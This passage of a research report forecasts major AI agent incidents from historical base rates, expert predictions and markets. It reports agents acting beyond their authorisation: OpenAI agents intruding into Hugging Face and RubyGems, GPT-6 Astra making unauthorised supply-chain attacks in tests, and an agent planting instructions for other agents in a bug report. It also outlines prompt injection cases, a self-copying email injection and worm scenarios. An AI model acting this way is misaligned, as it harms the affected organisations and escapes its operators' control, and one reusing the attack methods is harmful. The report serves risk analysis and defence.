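| Planted text sways opinions or purchases | 5 | Hidden prompts on web pages, October 2025, with unknown effect |
| An agent loses money | 3 | Theft from a cryptocurrency wallet, May 2026 |
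| An attack on self-driving cars | 1 | None known |
| Nothing very bad | 5 | – |

Jagielski admitted that the question might have no clear answer even in hindsight. Respondents had to decide for themselves what "worst" meant, and none of the published answers includes a probability. Jagielski planned a follow-up at the end of 2025, but none seems to have appeared.

The largest group of respondents worried about coding agents because programmers already let them install software and download files. Yiming Zhang of Carnegie Mellon University imagined an agent that reads hidden instructions in a project's description file and then installs a package with a known flaw. The attack on Cline, seven weeks after the end of 2025, closely resembled this scenario. Some respondents thought people overstated the risk because coding agents would mostly work on code that their owners trusted, but Cline's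 agent read bug reports from the public.

The wallet theft came three months after Cline. According to the OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an attacker posted a message in Morse code on the social network X and tricked the chatbot Grok and a cryptocurrency agent called Bankrbot into sending away tokens worth $150,000 to $200,000. The loss was at most 2% of the $10 million threshold for a major incident.

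Two sceptics made forecasts that are easier to check. Zhang guessed that prompt injection would cause less than $10 million in damage by the end of 2025, because people would not yet give agents enough access. Juliette Pluto of Google DeepMind predicted that no indirect prompt injection in the wild would be covered by two major publications, such as the New York Times and the Washington Post.

Both forecasts seem to have been right. No known case in 2025 caused losses on that scale, and in the spying campaign that made headlines in November, the attackers gave Claude their instructions directly rather than through planted text. Pluto's forecast is the best worded in the poll because anyone can check it in a newspaper archive. Neither forecast is strong evidence of skill. Past technologies seldom had a major incident in their first year of wide use, so someone who always predicted a year without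 one would usually have been right too.

### The "Challenger disaster" that did not happen

Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", has repeatedly predicted a major attack. In *AI's Security Crisis*, an episode of the podcast Screaming in the Cloud, he said he was "very confident" that there would be a headline-grabbing breach within six months. He posted the episode on 13 August 2025 and noted that it had been recorded a few weeks earlier (Willison, 2025), so the six months ended by 13 February 2026 at the latest. The tampered version of Cline appeared on 17 February, after that deadline, and it didn't pass the notice test.

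By then Willison had made a new prediction in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (Willison, 2026), that coding agent security would have a "Challenger disaster" within the year. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. Many people had known that its O-rings, a type of seal, were unreliable, but every safe launch made NASA more confident, as he explained in Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union* (2026). In the worst version of his forecast, a prompt injection worm infects programmers' computers and adds itself to the packages they can publish.

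Willison admitted that he makes such a prediction every six months and that "every six months it doesn't happen". On 8 August 2026 he wrote that he would dearly like 2026 to prove him wrong (Willison, 2026). A podcast he posted on 29 November has a chapter called "The Challenger disaster that didn't happen: prompt injection" (Willison, 2026). A "Challenger disaster" has no defined minimum size, so he could have counted the Hugging Face intrusion as a successful prediction, but the podcast covers it in a separate chapter.

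If "very confident" meant 80%, Willison was equally sure about 2026, and the two predictions were independent, there was only a 4% chance that both would fail. In the main reference class, technologies had a major incident in about 4% of their early years. At that rate, the chance of 18 months without one is about 94%. The two failed predictions are therefore weak evidence for the lower rate.

Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who argues that companies take such risks anyway because of the normalisation of deviance. This is Diane Vaughan's term for what happens when an organisation ignores safety rules, gets away with it, and comes to treat the unsafe practice as normal. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable models take important actions and drop human checks because "it worked last time", mistaking the absence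 of a successful attack for good security.

There is some evidence that people become careless when checking an agent's requests. In an Anthropic study, 1,053 paid testers approved or refused an agent's requests, one of which Anthropic had replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused that command, according to Willison. But Anthropic was using the study to promote an automatic alternative, and testers may take less care than people protecting their own files.

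Rehberger's argument includes no date, so it is consistent with any length of time without an incident. It gives companies a reason to keep their safeguards, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide whether the disaster will come in one year or ten.

### Why attackers may have held back

In 2025 Willison thought there had been no attacks because few people had connected agents to anything valuable. That explanation has weakened as agents have spread.

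Javier Rando of ETH Zurich gave another reason in Jagielski's poll. He said attackers have more profitable methods that take less effort, while prompt injection is slow and gives them little feedback about whether they are getting closer. The work-averse model is based on the same reasoning. Willison recounts a case from June 2026 that fits this reasoning well. Hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support bot to link the accounts to a new email address, and they didn't need to hide any instructions.

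Incident counts also seem to support Rando, but prompt injection's low rank in them may mostly reflect what the source databases record. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) reports that a panel of about 29 practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks of language models, while it came twelfth in a set of 6,639 labelled incidents. Much of that set comes from databases of flaws in particular software versions, and prompt injection is seldom a flaw of that kind.

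Better defences are a third possible reason. In a public challenge in 2026, about 2,000 people sent some 6,000 emails to an OpenClaw assistant to try to make it reveal a secret, and none succeeded. At the 0.5% success rate seen against the most resistant model in Gray Swan's competition, about 30 emails would have worked, although Gray Swan's contestants had an easier task. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts worked against recent Claude models in Claude Code.

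Rehberger then bypassed these defences with a method that he said worked 80% of the time. He got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run a program that inadvertently loaded a malicious file from the archive. The model never followed a planted instruction, so this wasn't prompt injection in the usual sense. Agents may therefore remain easy to attack even if models learn to ignore planted instructions.

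### Forecasts of an agent worm

Lemmer-Webber (2026) described a possible AI agent worm in *The first AI agent worm is months away, if that* on 5 March 2026, soon after the attack on Cline. The worm would start in an open-source project that used AI to review or write code, then spread to other projects using credentials it found on infected computers. It would also vary its methods between attacks, making it harder to detect.

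A fairly close match came three months later, when a self-replicating worm called Miasma used stolen credentials to plant malware aimed at coding agents, and GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories, according to *Self-replicating Miasma worm hits 73 Microsoft GitHub repositories in supply chain attack* (Constantin, 2026). In September attackers put a program called sckit into MemOS, which gives agents a memory. Sckit ran whenever an OpenClaw agent started or recalled something. It contained code for spreading to other packages, but nobody had seen it spread, according to *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (林, 2026). In October a worm that started through coding assistants took over 42 repositories belonging to 11 owners, according to *npm-Wurm testmetest* (dasTECHNO, 2026), an article written with AI assistance.

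Whether Lemmer-Webber was right depends on how strictly one reads the forecast. Shai-Hulud had already spread through open-source projects with stolen credentials in September 2025. The bolder predictions were that an AI reviewer or coding agent would let the worm in, and that the worm would vary its methods. Miasma and sckit, however, both began with a compromised account. A worm that learns as it spreads existed as a laboratory prototype in June (Mogensen, 2026, *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*), but there is no clear case of one in the wild.

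An agent tried something similar without an attacker in July 2026, while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well agents could hack. It tried to get malicious code into a stranger's open-source project and hid instructions for other coding agents in a bug report, but the attempts failed.

In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, published on 18 August, Miessler (2026) expects a worm to spread by email. In this scenario, attackers collect addresses for months and wait until most people have an AI reading their messages. They then send a message that makes each victim's AI hand over private data and forward the attack to the victim's contacts. Miessler expects the conditions for this attack to exist in late 2026 or early 2027 but gives no probability.

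No such worm had appeared by early December, but the forecast period had not ended. In one version of the scenario, victims don't notice for months that attackers are using their stolen passwords, so an attack may already have happened even if none is reported in spring 2027.

In September, OpenAI published examples of prompt injections that copy themselves in simulation, which its automated attacker GPT-Red had helped to find. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) describes the simplest one. An email contains instructions to reply in Spanish and to include the whole email at the end of each reply, so the assistant's reply carries the same instructions to the next reader. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools and now trains its models against such attacks. A demonstration like this can precede real attacks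 by only months, as it did with Word macros.

### Markets, analysts and incident counts

On Manifold, a prediction market site, people bet play money, and the price of an outcome serves as its estimated probability. The markets on agent incidents had only 7 to 27 traders each, so their prices are weak evidence.

At one point in 2025, traders in Manifold's *What AI safety incidents will occur in 2025?* gave a 70% chance to an incident involving prompt injection in a live system. Even getting a bot to ban someone from a public chat room would have counted. They gave 46% to a cybersecurity incident caused by a misaligned agent, which required unambiguous proof that the system had acted maliciously and on purpose. One user objected that such proof never exists. When Replit's agent deleted a database, the loss of important live data counted as a cybersecurity incident, but nobody could prove that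 the agent had meant to do harm.

Two markets for 2026 have stricter criteria. Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident* requires more than $100 million in damage and stood at 25% in May. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't yet qualify because it has no published loss total. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* stood at 21% in April. It covers companies worth over $10 billion that suffer damage from an agent their own staff started. The harm to Hugging Face would not count because OpenAI had started the agents.

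The State of AI Report's *When Does an AI Attack Become a Diplomatic Incident?* predicts that in 2026 an attack using deepfakes or agents will lead to the first emergency debate on AI security at NATO or the United Nations. The prediction has clear criteria but no probability. A scheduled debate, like the one the UN Security Council held in September 2025, doesn't count. No such emergency debate is known to have taken place. The outcome depends on diplomats as much as attackers, since an attack that cost billions would not count if governments handled it domestically.

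One statistical model forecasts the number of AI incidents rather than the date of the first large one. It extrapolates yearly totals from the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported harms, and projects 6 to 11 times as many incidents a year by 2030, or growth of about 43% to 62% a year over five years. Anyone will be able to check the result. The model did well in a test on 2024, when reports surged, but it didn't beat a simple average in every test year.

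But the database, like the Agent Incident Registry, counts every event once whatever its size, and one person compiled about half of the reports. Growth in the total therefore doesn't reliably show whether a major agent incident has happened.

### Errors about timing and errors about kind

Forecasters who predicted prompt injection attacks understood the weakness but mostly underestimated how long attackers would take to exploit it on a large scale. Attackers targeted coding agents and wallets, as some of Jagielski's respondents expected, but only after 2025 had ended, and the losses were small. Willison also correctly predicted that programmers' tools would become a target.

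Forecasters who expected a prompt injection attack failed to foresee the Hugging Face intrusion because it was a different kind of incident, and allowing more time would not have corrected that error. The intrusion was not an isolated case. In September 2026, researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had attacked the package registry RubyGems in May (Willison, 2026).

Jagielski's poll asked about prompt injection, so its respondents can't be blamed for this omission. Some of the sceptics argued that models "just being dumb" would do more harm. That explanation fits the Replit case, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did harm because they were so capable. Manifold's traders had also taken misaligned agents seriously a year earlier.

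Experts' dates for a prompt injection disaster deserve less weight than the historical lags, because experts have repeatedly predicted one too early. However, a forecast of any major agent incident also has to include accidents, which can happen before attackers take an interest in agents.

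## Forecasting AI agent incidents from the base rate

If experts' dates deserve less weight than the historical lags, the lags should be tested too. One test is to apply them to agents at the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025, each time estimating the chance of a first major incident by December 2026. These probabilities, like the later forecasts, are this report's own estimates.

### Testing the base rate on the past

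S(t) is the share of past technologies that had no major incident t years after widespread adoption. If a technology has already gone s years without one, the chance of a first major incident in the next T years is

1 − S(s + T)/S(s).

Agents came into wide use in about 2025, so December 2026 counts as one year after adoption. At the end of 2023, adoption was two years away, so s is −2 and T is 3. In the main reference class, S(−2) is 100% and S(1) is 75%, so the chance is 25%. A year later, s is −1. The attack on The DAO came a year before smart contracts were in wide use, so S(−1) is 87.5% and the chance is 1 − 75/87.5, or 14%.

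If chatbots that search the web counted as agents, the start of adoption would move back to 2023. The table shows both starting dates and the results for a constant hazard.

| Forecast made at the end of | Curve, adoption in 2025 | Constant hazard, adoption in 2025 | Curve, adoption in 2023 | Constant hazard, adoption in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 25% | 16% | 14% | 40% |
| 2024 | 14% | 16% | 0% | 29% |
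| 2025 | 14% | 16% | 0% | 16% |

The constant-hazard figures use 1 − (E/(E + T))^7, where 7 is the number of major incidents in the main class and E is the total years at risk. E was 39 at the end of 2023, compared with 42 today, because serverless functions had been at risk for three fewer years. If adoption was in 2023, the first forecast is 1 − (39/42)^7, or 40%. If adoption was in 2025, only the year after adoption counts, so the forecast hardly changes from one date to the next.

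By December 2026, no attack on agents had clearly passed a size threshold, and every forecast in the table had put the chance below 50%. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If the outcome here counts as 0, a forecast of 14% scores 0.02, one of 50% scores 0.25, and one of 80% scores 0.64.

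The result reverses under the notice test because the Hugging Face intrusion made news around the world, so the same 14% forecast scores 0.74. The base rate did well on attacks and badly on agent incidents in general, though one outcome isn't enough to tell whether 14% was a better forecast than 30%.

Forecasting with the base rate would also have been harder in practice than in this test. All seven incidents in the main class had happened by 2021, so a forecaster in 2023 could have known about them. But nobody in 2023 knew that agents would come into wide use in 2025, and a forecaster who expected wide use in 2030 would have put the chance close to zero.

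### What the base rate gives for 2027 and 2028

If adoption came in 2025, s is 1 in December 2026. The curve then gives a 0% chance of a first major attack on agents by the end of 2028, because no technology in the main class had a lag of between one and five years. With only eight cases, the absence of lags in that range could easily be due to chance.

A smoother forecast uses two hazard rates, which fit the main class better than a constant rate does. They are about 4% a year in the first four years after adoption and 29% a year after that. If agents came into wide use in 2023, the lower rate would apply until the end of 2027. The next two years would then include one year at each rate, for a total hazard of 0.33 and a 28% chance of an incident (1 − e^(−0.33)).

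| Assumption | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Curve, adoption in 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Curve, adoption in 2023 | 0% | 17% |
| Two hazard rates, adoption in 2025 | 4% | 8% |
| Two hazard rates, adoption in 2023 | 4% | 28% |
| Constant hazard | 15% | 28% |

The early rate of 4% a year is based on one incident, DroidDream, in 25 years at risk, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to 22%. Agents have already had two near misses, the tampered version of Cline and the malicious OpenClaw add-ons, which makes 4% look too low. A reasonable starting point is a hazard of 10% a year, about halfway between the early rate and the constant one.

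### Reasons to expect an attack sooner

AI agents went from 1% to 25% adoption in two or three years, while npm took about four. A large user base also makes the absolute thresholds easy to reach. But browser plug-ins spread even faster and had the longest known lag, so adoption alone justifies only a moderate increase over the base rate.

Many agents also run on the same few models. Some attack strategies in Gray Swan's competition worked against models from several companies, so an attacker who finds a good one may be able to use it against many products. The products still let agents do different things, and the attacker has to adapt the attack to each.

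The largest change is in how much effort an attack takes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks. In April 2026, it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to take over a small, weakly defended network from start to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built Zero Energy, a much harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed.

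Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the test, Zero Energy, took five months to build. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. Its fastest run took just over five hours and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429.

Real attacks would be harder than AISI's test, because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the outside testing company Irregular reported results on tasks that involve finding unknown flaws in real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy tasks, up from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the hardest category.

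Criminals may soon have similar abilities without safeguards. Freely downloadable models were six to ten months behind the best ones on hacking in 2025, and AISI has since found a smaller gap. If the gap stays below a year, criminals could run something like GPT-6.2 Astra on their own computers before the end of 2027. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task the best models could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that pace, the tasks would become about six times as long within a year, which is a reason not to assume a constant hazard rate.

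In the work-averse model, attackers move to a new target sooner when exploits take less work to write. But AI models that can break into Zero Energy, an ordinary company network, make old targets more profitable as well as new ones, which gives attackers less reason to switch to attacking AI agents.

Some criminals are nonetheless building tools for planting instructions where agents will read them, according to *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026). For older software, the sale of a ready-made tool predicted real attacks much better than a proof of concept did.

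Prompt injection still has no complete remedy. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*). *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) found that models that had done well in public tests still follow planted instructions if the attacker is capable enough. As with SQL injection, though, a remedy probably affects how long attacks continue more than when they start.

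### Reasons to expect a longer wait

The company that provides a model can change the model or its filters for all customers at once. Owners of hijacked cameras had to install updates themselves, and few did. Such central fixes help less with agents such as OpenClaw, which people run on their own computers.

Attackers also still have easier options. Murphy and Stone argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) that vulnerable companies have always been plentiful, and that a shortage of skilled people has limited the number of cyberattacks. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. They expect many more attacks on such companies because AI removes much of the need for skilled people.

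Attackers seem to have begun using AI agents against familiar targets, which doesn't require them to learn how to attack agents. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026 (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine hacking software written for security testers with cheap open models, and none of the weaknesses they exploit are new. But attackers in the main reference class also had easier options, so the historical lags already include the delay from trying those first.

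### What Project Glasswing shows about defence

Defenders use the same AI, and the best evidence of what they gain from it comes from Project Glasswing. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. IBM joined in May. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* compares these 13 organisations, including Anthropic, with 267 Chinese companies that Anthropic's terms excluded.

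From October 2025 to September 2026, the number of flaws published in the Glasswing members' products rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese companies, or about 36 more per member each month. Flaws that a member's own staff found rose from about 4 a month to 32. The increase was smaller, about 40%, when measured against 26 large companies outside China over a period that ended in May.

The study found no sign that the extra reports led to more attacks, although publishing a flaw also tells attackers about it. The share of the members' flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, while the number of exploited flaws did not change. If attackers exploit 2 of 100 published flaws one year and 2 of 220 the next, the share falls by more than half, but users face just as many exploited flaws. The study's data rule out a doubling of the number of exploited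 flaws but not a moderate rise or fall.

Encouragingly, the study found that vendors fixed reported flaws about as fast as before, and that outside researchers who had searched the members' code moved on to other companies' software. But Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, while the extra publications came to only about 470 a month, so many known flaws may still be waiting for a fix.

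The study has two larger limits for a forecast about agents. It covers ordinary software flaws, and an agent that obeys a planted instruction may not have such a flaw. It also covers a period when attackers had no model as good as Mythos. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that, as late as 22 September, officials had not seen attacks rise in line with the record number of patches. The study's data end on 28 October, so they cover only part of the increase that the NCSC has seen since September.

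Even before defenders had such AI, a serious flaw could do less harm than people feared. Attackers began exploiting Log4Shell within hours of its disclosure in December 2021, but there was less known exploitation than many experts had predicted.

### The forecast for attacks on agents

One way to combine these considerations is to multiply the starting hazard of 10% a year by a factor for each. The factors are judgement calls, but writing them down lets readers replace any they disagree with.

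| Consideration | Factor |
| --- | --- |
| Fast adoption | 1.5 |
| Few underlying models | 1.3 |
| Cheaper attacks | 2 |
| No complete remedy | 1 |
| Central updates | 0.8 |
| Easier targets remain | 1 |
| Defenders with AI | 0.9 |

The product is about 2.8, which raises the hazard to 28% a year. The chance of a first major attack on agents is then 24% by the end of 2027 (1 − e^(−0.28)) and 43% by the end of 2028. The factor for cheaper attacks matters most. Without it, the chances fall to 13% and 24%.

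Doubling a low starting hazard of 5% gives a 10% chance of a first major attack by the end of 2027 and 18% by the end of 2028. Quadrupling a high starting hazard of 15% gives 45% and 70% by the same dates. These figures assume that neither Cline nor the OpenClaw campaign counts as a major attack. If evidence emerges that the malicious add-ons hit 100 organisations, the first major attack has already happened.

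### The chance of a severe incident

Severe incidents, with at least $1 billion in documented loss, are much rarer. None of the first major incidents in the main class came close. Three later events might qualify on a generous reading:

- NotPetya in 2017, if a tampered software update counts as an attack on a build system.
- The MOVEit thefts in 2023, if estimates based on an average cost per victim count as documented loss.
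- The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025, if deceiving the people who approved a transfer counts as an attack on a smart contract.

If none of these counts as severe, the eight technologies have gone a combined 121 years without a severe incident, and the formula for events that have never happened gives a 0.8% chance of one in the next year. If all three count, the chance is 2.7%. Multiplying a value between the two, about 1.5%, by the same factor of 2.8 gives a hazard of roughly 4% a year for a severe attack on agents.

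A severe attack that uses agents as tools is more likely, because it can hit any company. The attacks on the payments company Change Healthcare in 2024, and on Bybit and Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, each cost more than $1 billion. Such attacks were less frequent over the past decade, perhaps one every two years, so one a year is a fair middle estimate for 2027 and 2028. If agents are essential to one in ten of them, the hazard is 10% a year. The one-in-ten share is a guess and could rise quickly.

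Accidents add perhaps 3% a year, for which there is hardly any evidence. The three hazards together come to about 17% a year.

| Event | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First major attack on agents | 24% (10% to 45%) | 43% (18% to 70%) |
| First severe attack on agents | 4% (1% to 10%) | 8% (2% to 20%) |
| First severe agent incident of any kind | 16% (5% to 35%) | 29% (10% to 55%) |

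*Cyber chief*, from the UK government's NCSC in November 2026, warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years. Such an attack could cost far less than $1 billion, so the warning is compatible with all the figures in the table.

### Models built from the steps of an attack

The historical approach assumes that the future resembles earlier technologies. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) avoids that assumption by building nine models of attacks that use AI, from simple phishing to state espionage. Each model calculates the expected damage per year by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage per success.

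AI could greatly increase the harm from cyberattacks without a breakthrough in any one part of an attack. As a hypothetical example, suppose 50 gangs each make 20 attempts a year, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $200,000. The expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises each of these four quantities by half, the damage rises about fivefold, to $101 million.

The model calculates the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the attacker's steps, such as getting in, avoiding detection and reaching the valuable systems. Each probability assumes the previous step worked. Estimators judged how these probabilities would change if an AI could solve particular tasks from two hacking benchmarks. Thousands of random draws from the estimates then produced a range for the total.

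In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. The two exceptions were espionage by the most capable states and ransomware against large companies. Murray and colleagues attribute these exceptions partly to their method, in which language models stood in for experts in eight of the nine scenarios and sometimes gave ranges that were too narrow. Nine human experts made the estimates for the remaining scenario, ransomware against small companies. Their estimates of the increase were far larger than those language models gave for the same scenario, in places by more than a factor of ten.

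Murray and colleagues warn against reading their results as forecasts. The models leave out defenders' responses, rare catastrophes and entirely new kinds of attack. They also describe yearly damage, not the date of a first large event. A thousand small frauds can have the same expected cost as one disaster, but only the disaster would be a severe incident.

The two approaches have nearly opposite weaknesses. A model built from steps can include a change that has no precedent, such as an attack that costs $50, but it misses any cause of delay that its makers don't think of. In 1990, every step towards a macro virus would have looked easy, so a model built then would have predicted an outbreak years before Concept. The historical lags include such delays without explaining them. Murray and colleagues' models also cover agents and other AI only as tools, so they are relevant to the forecast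 for severe incidents but barely to the forecast for attacks on agents.

### If accidents count

Past attack surfaces caused large-scale harm when somebody chose to exploit them. Agents can also cause a major incident without an attacker, and the reference class leaves out such incidents. This objection is hard to answer because the only agent incident to pass the notice test so far was an accident.

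It was also one of many such incidents. Over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple means such as reusing exposed passwords (Martin's September article). In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. AISI announced on 1 October that it had tightened the security of its own tests in response, though it still had work to do.

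With no past technologies to compare, a forecast has to rely on the agents' own short record. In about two years of wide use, no accident is known to have passed a size threshold. The formula for events that have never happened is 1 − E/(E + T), where E is the years of use so far and T is the years ahead. It gives a 33% chance of such an accident by the end of 2027 and 50% by the end of 2028. One past accident has passed the notice test, which raises the exponent on E/(E + T) to two, so the chance of another is 56% by the end of 2027 and 75% by the end of 2028.

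These figures are very uncertain because the record is so short, but they are not obviously too high. OpenAI has already notified dozens of organisations affected by its models, and the size threshold is 100.

| First major incident by size | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks on agents only | 24% | 43% |
| Attacks on agents or accidents | 49% | 72% |

Accepting the objection therefore doubles the forecast for 2027 and makes a major incident more likely than not by the end of 2028. The forecast also comes to depend on how a few AI companies run their tests and how much freedom owners give their agents, because these affect the chance of an accident. The chance of an attack depends largely on what criminals find profitable.
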